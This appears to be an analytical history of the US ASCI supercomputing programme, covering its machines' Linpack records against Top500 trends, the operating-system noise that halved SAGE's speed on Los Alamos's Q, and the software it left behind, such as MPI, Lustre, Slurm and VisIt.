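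In 2004, a quarter of BlueGene/L took the Linpack record from the Earth Simulator, running about twice as fast. Based on IBM's planned power, that quarter needed about 0.25 megawatts, compared with an estimated 10 megawatts for the Earth Simulator. Even if BlueGene/L used twice its planned power and the Earth Simulator used only a third of its estimate, the Earth Simulator would still have used more than six times as much power for about half the speed.

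The Linpack results settle the argument about efficiency, but they are a poor guide to performance on climate models. Linpack mostly uses data already in a processor's cache, so it hardly tests the memory speed that vector users were paying for. BlueGene/L's design also suited only some kinds of problem.

ASCI's defenders can also point out that vector arithmetic never went away. By 2005 ordinary PC processors could apply one instruction to several numbers at once, and graphics chips could apply one to many more. Reed and colleagues describe modern supercomputers as built from nodes that combine ordinary processors with up to six graphics chips. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the Top500 in 2020, has vector instructions in its main processors.

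But a vector supercomputer's usefulness depended as much on memory fast enough to keep its processors busy as on arithmetic speed. The table shows how many bytes per second the memory could supply for each flop/s of peak speed.

| Machine | Year | Bytes per second for each flop/s |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 4 |
| ASCI's request for Purple | 2002 | at least 1 |
| Graphics chips in Livermore's Sierra | 2018 | about 0.12 |
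| Fugaku | 2020 | about 0.3 |

Relative to its arithmetic speed, the Earth Simulator's memory was more than 30 times as fast as that of Sierra's graphics chips. In absolute terms, the graphics chip's memory is much faster, at about 900 gigabytes per second against 32 for one of NEC's processors. A program limited by memory speed therefore runs much faster on a modern machine, but it uses only a small share of the machine's arithmetic speed. Programmers have adapted by rewriting their programs to reuse data while it is in the cache, which is the kind of work that took NCAR years.

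The National Research Council correctly predicted that memory would fall further behind processors in speed and that many programs would suffer. It also expected government to be almost the only buyer of processors with very fast memory, but demand for graphics chips, first for games and later for AI, made such processors a mass-market product. Traditional vector machines benefited little. In 2022, Reed and colleagues could name only one large company still committed to them, NEC.

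## Did ASCI make supercomputers faster than they would have been?

In a 2009 speech accepting an Energy Department award, which Larzelere reprints, Reis said that parallel computing, driven by the stewardship programme, had made supercomputers 10,000 times faster in 15 years. Chips that doubled in performance every 18 months would have made them about 1,000 times faster over the same period, which leaves a factor of ten for ASCI and all other changes in supercomputing combined.

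The Top500 lists suggest that ASCI brought the first teraflop/s machines forward by three or four years but had little effect on the growth of supercomputing as a whole. Real programs gained less speed than the lists imply. On one important program, a $215 million machine ran at less than half its expected speed, though its users were happy with it.

### The fastest machine in the world

In November 1994 the world's fastest computer was a Fujitsu vector machine at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, which ran Linpack at 170 gigaflop/s. In November 2005 it was BlueGene/L, at 280.6 teraflop/s. The top speed had risen about 1,650 times in 11 years, doubling roughly every 12 months. Moore's law would have given an increase of about 160 times.

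The speed of the top-ranked machine had been rising as quickly before ASCI bought anything. When the rankings began in June 1993, the fastest machine ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s, according to TOP500 (2018). Seventeen months later the Fujitsu machine reached 170 gigaflop/s, which is a doubling every 11 months. But it was still in first place in November 1995, and measured to that date the doubling time is 19 months. Two and a half years is too short for a reliable baseline.

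Growth was uneven after ASCI began, too.

| Period | Fastest machine at start and end | Linpack speed (gigaflop/s) | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to November 1994 | Thinking Machines CM-5, Fujitsu | 59.7 to 170 | 2.8 times | 11 months |
| November 1994 to June 1997 | Fujitsu, Red | 170 to 1,338 | 7.9 times | 10 months |
| June 1997 to June 2001 | Red, White | 1,338 to 7,226 | 5.4 times | 20 months |
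| June 2001 to November 2005 | White, BlueGene/L | 7,226 to 280,600 | 39 times | 10 months |

For four years after Red, the record rose more slowly than Moore's law, even though ASCI held it throughout. ASCI's machines jumped ahead of the trend twice, with Red and with BlueGene/L, both times by using far more processors. The machines in between got most of their gains from better chips. Purple reached 75.8 teraflop/s on Linpack, 57 times Red's speed in 1997, with only a third more processors. Moore's law would have produced about a 47-fold increase over those eight years. BlueGene/L was 210 times as fast as Red, with 14 times as many processors.

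### The machines ASCI did not buy

The machines that other customers were buying at the same time are a better guide than Moore's law to what supercomputer buyers would have done without ASCI. The table's figures for 1999 to 2001 come from TOP500 (1999), TOP500 (2000) and TOP500 (2001). The last row leaves out a smaller Blue Gene at IBM's own research centre, because ASCI had helped to pay for the design.

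| List | Fastest ASCI machine (teraflop/s on Linpack) | Fastest other machine | ASCI speed divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | Red, 2.38 | Cray T3E at an unnamed US government site, 0.89 | 2.7 |
| November 2000 | White, 4.94 | IBM SP at the Naval Oceanographic Office, 1.42 | 3.5 |
| June 2001 | White, 7.23 | IBM SP at Lawrence Berkeley, 2.53 | 2.9 |
| November 2002 | Half of Q, 7.7 | Earth Simulator, 35.9 | 0.2 |
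| November 2004 | A quarter of BlueGene/L, 70.7 | NASA's Columbia, 51.8 | 1.4 |
| November 2005 | BlueGene/L, 280.6 | NASA's Columbia, 51.8 | 5.4 |

Machines outside ASCI took about three years to match Red, which ran Linpack at 1.34 teraflop/s in June 1997. None had done so by November 1999, and only the Navy's IBM SP had by November 2000. That machine used the same type of processor as White, so ASCI's contracts with IBM may have helped its development. Hitachi, which had no ASCI contract, built a machine for the University of Tokyo that reached 1.71 teraflop/s by June 2001. The sceptics who thought a teraflop/s impossible before 2000 were about right for machines outside ASCI.

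ASCI's machines lost their lead to the Earth Simulator in 2002, and the first part of BlueGene/L only narrowly beat NASA's Columbia in 2004. By the end of 2005 ASCI was well ahead again.

ASCI had a much smaller effect on the TOP500 list as a whole. The combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines was 1.17 teraflop/s in June 1993 and, by Larzelere's figure, 2,290 in November 2005. It doubled every 13.6 months, also much faster than Moore's law. Larzelere's appendix lists eleven ASCI machines, whose speeds add up to about 435 teraflop/s. Some were no longer running in 2005, but even all eleven would have made up only 19% of the total. Without them, the doubling time would have been 14.0 months.

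Most of the growth came from buyers with no connection to nuclear weapons. According to Larzelere, Linux clusters made up 72% of the systems on the 2005 list and nearly half of its combined speed.

The list's growth slowed later, although the weapons laboratories kept buying some of the world's fastest machines. Data Center Knowledge's *Top500* (2020) describes a chart by Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, in which growth averaged "180 percent" a year until 2013. This must mean that each year's total was about 180% of the one before, because growth of 180% a year would have multiplied the total more than 350,000 times by 2005, and the actual increase was about 2,000 times. From November 2005 to June 2018, the doubling time was nearly 17 months. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause for the slowdown but suspected that chips were improving more slowly.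 That fits the view that chips and the general market drove most of the growth, and that ASCI mainly affected the top few places.

### Checking the official figures

The speed of Livermore's best machine increased by a factor of about 20,500 between 1994 and 2005, from 13.7 gigaflop/s to 280.6 teraflop/s. Larzelere gives the factor as "over 23,000", but he seems to have divided by the 12.1 gigaflop/s of IBM's best computer in 1994 instead.

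He also credits ASCI with a 90-fold increase in computing power between November 1995 and November 1999. By the list speeds he quotes, that is roughly true of Livermore alone:

| Laboratory | 1995 (gigaflop/s) | 1999 (gigaflop/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 25.3 | 2,144 | 85 times |
| Los Alamos | 59.7 | 1,608 | 27 times |
| Sandia | 142 | 2,379 | 17 times |
| All three | 227 | 6,131 | 27 times |

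A 27-fold increase in four years is still impressive, because Moore's law would have given about a sixfold increase. The 1999 speeds also confirm that he was wrong to put both Blue machines above 3 teraflop/s on Linpack.

Over the longer period, the three laboratories' fastest machines sped up about as much as the others at the top of the list. Their combined speed rose from 217 gigaflop/s in November 1994 to 331 teraflop/s in 2005, about 1,500 times as much, while the world record rose 1,650 times. Livermore caught up from far behind, but Sandia and Los Alamos had started near the top of the list.

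### How much of the speed reached real programs?

All these comparisons use Linpack. Computerworld's *Supercomputer race* explains that a user can choose the size of the matrix so that every processor has equal work and stays busy. Ordinary programs are harder to divide evenly. Even on Linpack, a machine may not reach its best speed at first. White ran at 40% of its peak in November 2000 and at 59% seven months later, with the same number of processors.

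The share of peak that other programs reached varies enormously.

| Program | Machine | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Global atmosphere simulation | Earth Simulator | 65% |
| Fluid simulation for fusion research | Earth Simulator, 512 of 640 nodes | 45% |
| Fluid-flow test program | Blue Pacific | about 31% |
| Solidifying tantalum, atom by atom | BlueGene/L | over 27% |
| NCAR's climate programs | Two IBM systems | 4.5% and 5.7% |
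| NCAR's ocean and climate models | Roadrunner | 2% at most (estimate) |

The figure for the fusion program comes from *Performance Modeling the Earth Simulator and ASCI Q*, a 2003 talk by Kerbyson, Hoisie and Wasserman of Los Alamos. Richard Loft, who directed supercomputing research at NCAR, made the estimate for Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos in 2008. He told Computerworld that a Top500 ranking gives only an upper limit on what a computer can do.

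The higher figures come from programs that suited their machines, and several were record attempts that teams had spent months preparing. The climate figures are more typical of large programs that have grown over decades. The weapons programs are largely classified, so outsiders have to judge from test programs and open science. The laboratories also ran smaller jobs, and *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) urged the programme to buy more capacity for them.

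Low shares of peak matter to the comparison with Moore's law because the 1994 record holder was a vector computer. Suppose a program with irregular data ran at 40% of peak on a vector computer and at 5% on a massively parallel one. With its share of peak down by a factor of eight, that program would have sped up only about 200-fold while Linpack sped up 1,650-fold. Moore's law would have given a 160-fold gain. The percentages are illustrative, but within the range in the table. Programs like the tantalum simulation did get most of the 1,650-fold gain.

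### Why Q ran at half speed

When Los Alamos installed Q, users were delighted with how much faster their programs ran. Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, who worked in a performance analysis group at the laboratory, asked in *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (2003) whether the programs were running as fast as they should. They could not tell from Q's Linpack speed, which at 68% of peak was normal for a machine of this kind.

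The group tested SAGE, a program of about 150,000 lines that simulates compressible fluids on a grid. They already had a mathematical model that predicted the time for one cycle of SAGE from the speed of a single processor and of the network. The model's error was typically under 10% on earlier machines, including all the ASCI ones. On 4,096 of Q's processors, a cycle took twice as long as the model predicted.

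The first clue was that the gap disappeared when one of the four processors in every node was left idle. On more than 256 nodes, SAGE ran faster with three processors per node than with four. Cycles that should all have taken the same time also varied from 0.7 to more than 3 seconds.

Most of the extra time went into an operation that combines a number from every processor and sends the result back to all of them. At 4,096 processors, SAGE was spending more than half its time on this operation. The team rewrote it to run seven times faster, which should have sped up SAGE by 78%, but SAGE barely improved. The network and the message-passing software therefore did not cause the slowdown.

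That left the nodes, each of which ran a full operating system designed for ordinary servers, with background programs that monitored the hardware, managed files and checked that other nodes were still working. These programs could use a spare processor if the node had one, but when SAGE was using all four, they had to interrupt it. However, when the team gave each processor 1,000 seconds of pure calculation, none lost more than 2.5% of its time to interruptions, which seemed far too little to halve a program's speed.

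This happens because SAGE's processors have to wait for each other. Suppose each processor calculates for 1 millisecond and then waits until all the others have finished. Suppose also that the operating system interrupts each processor for 10 milliseconds, at random, in one step out of every 10,000. A single processor loses only 0.1% of its time. With *N* processors, the chance that at least one is interrupted in a given step is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*, and one interrupted processor delays them all.

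| Processors | Chance that a step is delayed | Average time per step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.001 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 34% | 4.4 |
| 8,192 | 56% | 6.6 |

The operating system is no busier on the large machine than on the small one, but the program runs more than six times slower on the large one. If all the interruptions happened at the same moment, the processors would all lose the same 10 milliseconds, and the loss would stay at 0.1% on a machine of any size. The loss would also be small if the processors worked for a full second between waits, because a delay of 20 or 30 milliseconds would then add only 2% or 3%. Linpack communicates rarely, so it did not reveal the problem, and Petrini and colleagues expected a fix to speed it up by only a few per cent.

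Researchers traced the interruptions by timing a million 1-millisecond calculations on every processor. Every node had a brief interruption from the cluster software eight times a second, and two longer ones, of 15 and 18 milliseconds, every 30 seconds. One node in each group of 32 froze for a third of a second once a minute. A simulation indicated that the short, frequent interruptions on every node slowed a program more than the long freezes did when the program synchronised every millisecond.

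In January 2003 the team removed about ten background programs from every node, made another run half as often, and moved several more onto one node in each group of 32. They then kept SAGE off that node and another busy one in each group. They could not remove the most frequent interruptions without rewriting the core of the operating system. The table shows how many million grid cells SAGE could update each second.

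| Set-up | Processors used | Million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 8,192 | 69 |
| One processor idle in every node | 6,144 | 129 |
| After the changes, average | 7,680 | 121 |
| After the changes, best cycles | 7,680 | 153 |
| Model's prediction | 8,192 | 178 |

Petrini and colleagues improved SAGE's performance by an average of 75%. The doubling they reported occurred only in the best cycles, and even the 75% depends on a starting figure they extrapolated from 4,096 processors. Leaving a quarter of the processors idle worked slightly better on average than the more careful repair. Still, the changes needed no new hardware, and before them SAGE ran at only about 39% of the speed the model predicted.

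Others had run into the problem before. Users of the similar Alpha machine in Pittsburgh had noticed that leaving a processor idle made running times more consistent, and Sandia had chosen a stripped-down operating system for most of Red's nodes, partly to keep background activity from slowing large programs. IBM did the same on BlueGene/L. Q used servers that Compaq also sold to other customers, with the software those customers needed. The commercial design that ASCI's planners preferred therefore had a drawback that appeared only at a scale few commercial customers would use.

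### What the lists cannot settle

The machines that ASCI did not buy are only a rough guide to how fast supercomputers would have been without it, because ASCI may have made some of them faster. PathForward had improved networks that other customers could buy, and Silicon Graphics built Columbia after learning on Blue Mountain how hard it was to make thousands of processors share one memory. If these machines would have been slower without ASCI, comparing ASCI's machines with them understates what the programme achieved.

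But the laboratories were already buying some of the world's fastest computers before ASCI was funded, and they would have continued without it. A more modest programme might have bought a teraflop/s machine in 1998 or 1999 instead of 1996. Computer companies would also have had more engineers free to work for other customers. If so, the comparison overstates ASCI's effect, and the lists don't show which error is larger.

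They also give the speed of a whole machine, which a weapons program could not always use. Livermore completed the first three-dimensional simulation of a primary's explosion in December 1999, when Blue Pacific ranked second in the world. But a weapons calculation had to fit on one of the machine's three linked parts, which had a peak speed of about 1.3 teraflop/s. Cray's T3E at the unnamed government site had the same peak speed as that one part. A computer big enough for the calculation would therefore probably have been on sale without ASCI, although Livermore would still have needed the money to buy one and a program that could run on it.

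## What software did ASCI leave to the rest of computing?

By early 1999 each of the three laboratories had a computer with a peak speed above one teraflop/s, but few programs that could use it. The laboratories had written most of their weapons programs for a single processor, and most of the experts who had developed the older models had retired. Messina told a conference that February that ASCI was spending $100 million a year to adapt the weapons programs to run on thousands of processors, according to Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software*. The department planned to spend less, $86 million a year, on the computers themselves.

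Larzelere writes that most direct attempts to convert the old programs were unsatisfactory, and that in some cases the laboratories started again from scratch. The new weapons programs are mostly classified, so other people could not use them. They could use the underlying software, which passes data between processors, stores files, divides the machine among users and draws pictures of the results.

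### How message passing works

Suppose a metal rod consists of eight cells, the left four at 100 degrees and the right four at 0. At each step, a cell's new temperature is the average of its two neighbours' old ones, and the cells at the ends stay fixed. Processor A stores cells 1 to 4 and processor B stores cells 5 to 8. Neither can read the other's memory, so each step goes like this:

1. A sends B the temperature of cell 4, which is 100. B sends A the temperature of cell 5, which is 0.
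2. Each processor waits for the other's message to arrive.
3. A sets cell 4 to (100 + 0) / 2 = 50, and B sets cell 5 to 50 in the same way. The other cells need no outside data.

The programmer has to write all of this explicitly, and a small mistake can stop the program. If A and B both wait to receive before they send, they wait forever.

Dividing the work more finely also makes communication a bigger share of it. A processor with a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 cells updates a million cells per step and sends the values on its six faces, or 60,000 numbers. If 1,000 processors divide the same cube, each updates 1,000 cells and sends 600 numbers. The problem is worse in weapons simulations, because radiation can cross the whole system and a cell may depend on others far away.

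### Why the laboratories settled on MPI

In the early 1990s programmers had several other ways to use a parallel machine. They could write in a parallel language, such as High-Performance Fortran, and let the compiler arrange the messages. They could write inside a framework, a ready-made program that handles communication and calls the programmer's physics code. Or they could buy hardware whose processors all shared one memory. The laboratories tried most of these approaches. Sandia had lasting success with a framework called Sierra, but ASCI's programs did not adopt the parallel languages.

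Most of them used MPI, a library of functions for sending and receiving messages. A committee from computer companies, universities and laboratories published the standard in 1994, before ASCI existed. The standard drew on earlier work, including PVM from Oak Ridge. Argonne, another Energy Department laboratory outside the weapons programme, wrote MPICH, a free version that ran on many kinds of computer and helped establish the standard.

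Programming with MPI takes a lot of work, but it made the programs portable. The laboratories were about to buy machines from five companies, and a program that depended on one company's hardware might have had to be rewritten every three years. Many teams wrote a small library on top of MPI to handle their messages, so that they only had to revise the library when the machine changed. Mark Seager of Livermore described the policy as being "rigid" about the programming model and "flexible" about the machine's design and manufacturer.

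The policy caused problems on White, where programs that used MPI ran poorly on large numbers of processors. McCoy and colleagues name this as one reason a Livermore team missed its 2000 deadline for simulating a weapon's secondary, the second of its two stages. Another team got round the problem with threads, streams of instructions that share memory and so need fewer messages. It spent many months on the change, then ran a simulation of a complete weapon for 39 days on 1,024 processors. IBM later fixed its MPI software, and the team removed the threads. The work had been useful on only one machine, which is a good argument for the policy, although MPI did not fully satisfy Livermore until Purple arrived in 2005.

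### Lustre: saving the results

A simulation that runs for weeks has to save its state regularly, because some part of a large computer is likely to fail before the end. Programs on Blue Pacific had to write a separate file for every processor. ASCI wanted many processors to write to the same file at once, through a standard extension of MPI called MPI-IO. *The ASCI/DOD Scalable I/O History and Strategy* (Grider, 2004) describes a plan to achieve this by working with computer companies, standards bodies and universities, since the laboratories could not do it all themselves.

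A standard way to write files is of little use without fast storage. Lustre, a file system for large clusters, keeps the records about files, such as their names and locations, on separate servers from the data. A processor gets the locations of a file's pieces from the record server, then reads or writes the pieces directly. An operator can therefore increase both space and speed by adding data servers, according to Lustre Wiki's *Introduction to Lustre*.

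Livermore's MCR, the first machine to use Lustre in production, had 64 storage units that each delivered 70 megabytes per second, for a total of 4.48 gigabytes per second. At that rate, saving all six terabytes of White's memory would take 22 minutes, compared with almost 24 hours using one unit.

Lustre grew out of Coda, a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, rather than ASCI. According to Braam and Schwan (*Lustre*, 2002), storage companies contributed to the design and paid for some of the early programming, and the national laboratories took an interest soon afterwards. Peter Braam ran a small company, Cluster File Systems, and was looking for customers. In a set of slides from June 2001, he pitched Lustre as a possible file system "for the National Labs" (Braam, *Lustre*, 2001).

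ASCI then became one of Lustre's main backers through PathForward. LinuxDevices, a trade news site, reported that Cluster File Systems, Hewlett-Packard, the disk maker Seagate, several Linux companies and PathForward had designed Lustre over three years. There are no public figures for how they split the cost. The laboratories also had problems with Lustre. Livermore had hoped to use it across several computers at once but at times had to back away from that plan.

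Lustre has since had several owners, including Sun, which bought Braam's company in 2007, and Intel, which left the business in 2017, according to The Next Platform. Because the code is open source, users did not lose it when an owner lost interest. In 2010 a group of them set up a non-profit organisation, OpenSFS, to keep it going. *Lustre Parallel File System*, an undated insideHPC white paper, reported that 70% of the world's 100 fastest machines used it. HPE, which sells Lustre storage and so benefits from favourable findings, cites a study by the analysts Hyperion Research that found Lustre the most widely deployed parallel file system in high-performance computing.

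### Slurm: sharing the machine

Hundreds of people may want to use a large computer at once. A job scheduler keeps a queue of their requests, decides which nodes each job gets, and starts the program on those nodes. A good scheduler also runs smaller jobs on nodes that would otherwise sit idle. For example, if a job is using 600 of a machine's 1,000 nodes for another three hours and the next job in the queue needs 800, the scheduler can run a two-hour job on 300 of the idle nodes without delaying the 800-node job.

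SchedMD, the company that now maintains Slurm, dates the project to 2001, when Livermore was considering a move from manufacturers' own systems to commodity hardware and open-source software and found no suitable open-source resource manager. The name originally stood for Simple Linux Utility for Resource Management. *SLURM* (Jette, Dunlap and colleagues, 2002), a report by Livermore staff, describes a design meant to be open source, survive failures and run on Linux clusters of thousands of nodes, although Livermore had not yet built one that large.

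ASCI paid for the early development of the job scheduler Slurm at Livermore. Other companies and laboratories contributed later, and in 2010 two of the main developers founded SchedMD to sell support. McCoy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most Top500 machines used Slurm. AI companies also use it on their clusters.

### TotalView: finding mistakes

When a program freezes on a machine with several thousand processors, the programmer needs to know which processor is waiting, and for what. A debugger shows this by stopping the program and displaying its state. In March 1998, staff from the three laboratories wrote that existing debuggers could not handle the machines ASCI expected, which might have 20,000 processors.

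They recommended extending a commercial debugger, TotalView, instead of writing their own. TotalView came from BBN, the maker of Livermore's first massively parallel machine, and by then belonged to Dolphin. Dolphin split in 1999, and ASCI signed a PathForward contract with Etnus, the half that kept TotalView. The contract paid for a version that would work on tens of thousands of processors and handle the newer programming languages. ASCI's managers also decided to require TotalView support in contracts for new computers.

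By 2005 IBM, Silicon Graphics, Hewlett-Packard, Cray and Sun were all shipping TotalView. Larzelere takes this as proof of the research's value to industry, but one would also expect vendors to ship a product that their largest customer wrote into its contracts. TotalView is still on sale, but it never became free and open as Lustre and Slurm did.

### Solvers, archives and small kernels

The weapons laboratories also supported less visible software, mostly with other organisations.

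| Software | What it does | Who started it | Who paid | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSS | Moves old data to tape and keeps track of it | IBM and several Energy Department laboratories, from 1992 | The partners; ASCI paid for improvements | More than 40 computing centres in 2024 |
| hypre | Solves very large sets of equations | Livermore, late 1990s | ASCI, Livermore's own research fund and the department's Office of Science | Livermore's main simulation programs and outside researchers |
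| Trilinos | A collection of solvers and related tools | Sandia, about 2000 | ASCI and the Office of Science | Sandia's engineering programs and outside researchers |
| Portals | Passes messages with little help from the operating system | Sandia and the University of New Mexico, early 1990s | Mainly Sandia | Cray's XT machines, then a network made by the French company Bull |

Solvers became important because the new simulations used smaller cells. A simple program has to take shorter time steps as its cells shrink. An "implicit" method can take longer steps, but at every step it must solve a huge set of equations linking all the cells. If each processor only adjusts its cells to match their neighbours, a correction travels one cell per round and needs at least 1,000 rounds to cross a grid 1,000 cells wide. Multigrid methods, the speciality of the hypre library, also solve a rough version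 on a coarser grid. With cells 100 times as wide, the same correction can cross in ten rounds. Rob Falgout started hypre so that all of Livermore's simulation programs could share one solver library.

Sandia's small operating-system kernels were used for less time. Red's stripped-down operating system, Cougar, was Intel's version of a Sandia kernel called Puma. It saved memory and avoided interruptions. Red Storm and the first of Cray's XT machines used a descendant. But a minimal kernel can frustrate programmers who expect ordinary services, and by about 2008 Cray had replaced it with a trimmed version of Linux.

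### Where Linux clusters came from

The idea of building a fast computer from PCs came from outside ASCI. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker started the Beowulf project at NASA, which wanted a scientific workstation that cost less than $50,000. Their first machine connected 16 ordinary processors by Ethernet, the usual office network. *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (Bader 2026) shows that Beowulf's creators did not expect it to replace supercomputers. They designed it for one user at a time, thought it would be useful with up to a few tens of processors, and said that it complemented the industry's products.

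Bader gives more of the credit for Linux supercomputers to Roadrunner, a cluster at the University of New Mexico that shares its name with IBM's later machine at Los Alamos. It combined ordinary processors with Myrinet, a much faster commercial network, and had software that let many users share the machine. It opened to American scientists in April 1999. Bader designed Roadrunner, so his ranking of the two projects needs some caution. But the technical difference was real, because programs that constantly exchange data run badly over Ethernet.

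Sandia was working on the same problem in the late 1990s. Its CPlant project linked Alpha-based Compaq workstations and tried to make them behave like ASCI Red, using a modified Linux and the Portals software. CPlant grew by adding identical blocks of machines, a "scalable unit" approach that Livermore later borrowed.

Livermore turned to Linux partly out of frustration with manufacturers, who often refused to change their operating systems at its request and were slow to correct faults. Its programmers spent their time working around problems they were not allowed to fix. In 1999 Charlie McMillan, who had helped set the 100-teraflop/s target and had been trying Linux on his desktop computer, urged the computing centre to look at it seriously. There was also a practical need, because most of the laboratories' work consisted of two-dimensional calculations that did not need a whole ASCI machine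 and got in the way of the large ones that did.

### MCR

Livermore built two small clusters before asking for bids, in May 2002, on a much larger one, the Multiprogrammatic Capability Resource (MCR). Linux NetworX, a small company in Utah, supplied 1,152 nodes with two Intel processors each. By 2003 the machine had reached 7.63 teraflop/s on Linpack, slightly faster than White, which had cost about $100 million. Larzelere guesses from press releases that the laboratories' clusters each cost in the low tens of millions.

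MCR ranked fifth in the world in November 2002, when its installation was unfinished, and third by June 2003. This probably explains why Larzelere ranks it fifth and McCoy and colleagues rank it third.

Livermore bought MCR with money from its other research programmes, not from ASCI. Scientists in those programmes had no regular access to the weapons computers. But ASCI had paid for important parts of MCR's software and for Quadrics's improvements to its network. The other programmes got a cheap machine that might not work well, and ASCI found out whether the software it had funded worked on more than 1,000 nodes without making a weapons deadline depend on it.

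MCR almost immediately helped Livermore negotiate with IBM over Purple. IBM had proposed an early test system based on its usual shared-memory nodes. After MCR showed that a cluster could work at this scale, IBM agreed to build a 960-node Linux cluster instead. Livermore also declined IBM's job scheduler, which lowered the price further. According to Larzelere, savings like these made it possible to buy both Purple and BlueGene/L.

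Clusters were already spreading quickly elsewhere, and by 2005 they made up 72% of the Top500. Larzelere argues that their low price is a little misleading, because most of the computer science they needed had come from the expensive machines. That is partly true of the biggest clusters, which needed the file system and fast networks that ASCI had helped develop. But Linux, MPI, Beowulf and Myrinet came from outside ASCI, and most clusters on the list were far smaller than MCR.

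The weapons programme began buying clusters regularly. In 2007 headquarters created a separate budget line for them, and all three laboratories adopted Livermore's version of Linux, which they renamed TOSS. At the end of 2024 Livermore was installing TOSS on El Capitan, its largest machine.

### Open software for InfiniBand

Big clusters also needed a network that did not depend on one small supplier. InfiniBand, an open standard that several companies could build to, looked promising. But in 2002 Intel dropped its plans to make InfiniBand chips, and each remaining manufacturer supplied its own software, so a laboratory that chose one would again have depended on a single supplier.

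In 2004 manufacturers and users formed the OpenIB Alliance to write a single open-source version of the InfiniBand software for Linux, and the Energy Department provided some of the first money. Linux included the software's core from early 2005. That year Sandia bought Thunderbird, a cluster that joined 4,096 Dell servers by InfiniBand and ranked fifth in the world. Livermore followed in 2006 with six clusters built from identical units of about 144 nodes. The alliance later changed its name to OpenFabrics, and its software still supports most InfiniBand networks.

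### From graphics machines to graphics cards

Messina expected ASCI's stored results to reach 100 petabytes, far too much for anyone to read as numbers. Scientists instead extract a surface from the data, such as all the points at one temperature, and have a computer draw it. In 1998 Silicon Graphics had a near-monopoly on machines that could do this for very large simulations. All three laboratories bought its biggest ones, known as "Reality Monsters". These were expensive, and large sets of results overwhelmed them because only a few of their graphics units could work on one picture.

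Video games had meanwhile made PC graphics cards fast and cheap. One card could not hold an ASCI simulation, but a cluster of PCs could divide it among their cards. In one common method, each card draws its own share of the object and records the distance to every point in its picture. The cluster then compares the pictures and, for each point on the screen, keeps the colour of the nearest surface. ASCI paid Stanford University and the University of Virginia to work on this with the laboratories, and that work produced a program called Chromium. Within a few years all three laboratories had replaced their Silicon Graphics machines with Linux clusters of hundreds of PCs.

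Two programs for exploring the results, VisIt and ParaView, stayed in use much longer than Chromium. Livermore wrote VisIt. Kitware, a small company in New York State, began writing ParaView with Los Alamos in 2000 under a three-year ASCI contract, and Sandia joined later. Both programs use the Visualization Toolkit, an open-source library that Kitware's founders had written before ASCI began. The Office of Science and other agencies later helped pay for both, and scientists and engineers around the world use them today, mostly for work unrelated to weapons.

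ASCI also paid for better screens. Sandia combined the images from 48 projectors into a display 12 metres wide, and IBM developed a 22-inch screen under a small contract and later sold it. Larzelere says this screen had 92 million pixels, but the model IBM sold had 9.2 million.

### What would have existed anyway?

Without ASCI, PC clusters, MPI, HPSS and the Visualization Toolkit would certainly still have existed. ASCI paid to make this software work on larger machines, as it did with TotalView. The move to PC graphics cards was also coming, because sales to gamers had already paid for the cards' development. ASCI probably brought the move forward by a couple of years for people with very large simulations, which hurt Silicon Graphics, one of its own suppliers.

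Of the software ASCI supported, Lustre probably depended on it most. There were alternatives, including a commercial file system from IBM and a free one from Clemson University. But an open file system for thousands of nodes is hard to develop without thousands of nodes to test it on, and few customers would have tolerated its early faults. Though storage companies had been willing to start the work, they probably would not have continued for years to serve a handful of buyers, given how readily later owners gave Lustre up.

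Slurm is different because it was cheap to start. Four people signed the first design, and NASA had already paid for another scheduler, PBS, so some other laboratory could have written something similar. Livermore's advantage was that it expected large clusters, had staff who could write system software, and did not need to sell the result. The Energy Department's money for InfiniBand probably made a similar difference. The manufacturers could have afforded to write common software, but each had a reason to prefer its own, while a large customer that wanted to be able to change suppliers had no such reason.

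ASCI was nearly the only customer for the small kernels, which would barely have left the research stage without the weapons laboratories. Cray used them on very large machines for several years, and engineers learned how much of an ordinary operating system a supercomputer could do without. The kernels faded once Linux could do most of the same job.

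## How did ASCI change work inside the weapons laboratories?

ASCI made three rival laboratories plan their computing together, and it moved the writing of weapons programs from individual authors to teams of 20 or 30 people. It also changed how weapons designers learned their trade. Until 1992 they tested their judgement by seeing whether a device exploded as predicted. After that they had to compare new calculations with old tests, smaller experiments and their colleagues' opinions. The managers who ran ASCI mostly remember these changes as a success, but a physicist who studied the programming teams and several scholars who studied the designers were less comfortable with them.

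### Three rivals and one plan

The government founded Livermore in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and it expected competition with Los Alamos to help. The two laboratories entered rival designs for new weapons. The rivalry also provided a check, because weapons research was secret and almost the only outsiders who could review one laboratory's designs worked at the other. Sandia did the engineering for both and had less to compete over. Scientists at one laboratory tended to avoid hardware and software from another, a habit Larzelere calls the "not-invented-here" syndrome.

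Before ASCI, headquarters set policy and budgets but mostly kept out of technical decisions, relying on the laboratories to review one another. ASCI's planners put headquarters and the three laboratories on the same committees, an arrangement they called "One Program – Three Laboratories". An executive committee of ASCI leaders from each laboratory and headquarters oversaw joint teams that handled the simulation programs, the machines and the supporting software. Each year the teams wrote a plan for how the laboratories would work together over the next twelve months, and the committee reviewed it in the summer. Livermore's David Nowak, an early member, told Larzelere that this gave the programme "a single vision and voice in front of Congress".

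The laboratories were also supposed to share machines. ASCI originally planned to buy one computer of each new generation and rotate the location among the laboratories, so scientists at two of them would always be working remotely. Working remotely was harder than the planners expected, and in 1997 they added a separate effort to support it. When Los Alamos scientists ran simulations on White, for example, software at Livermore converted the results into many small files and sent them over a secure network to Los Alamos, where other software turned them into pictures.

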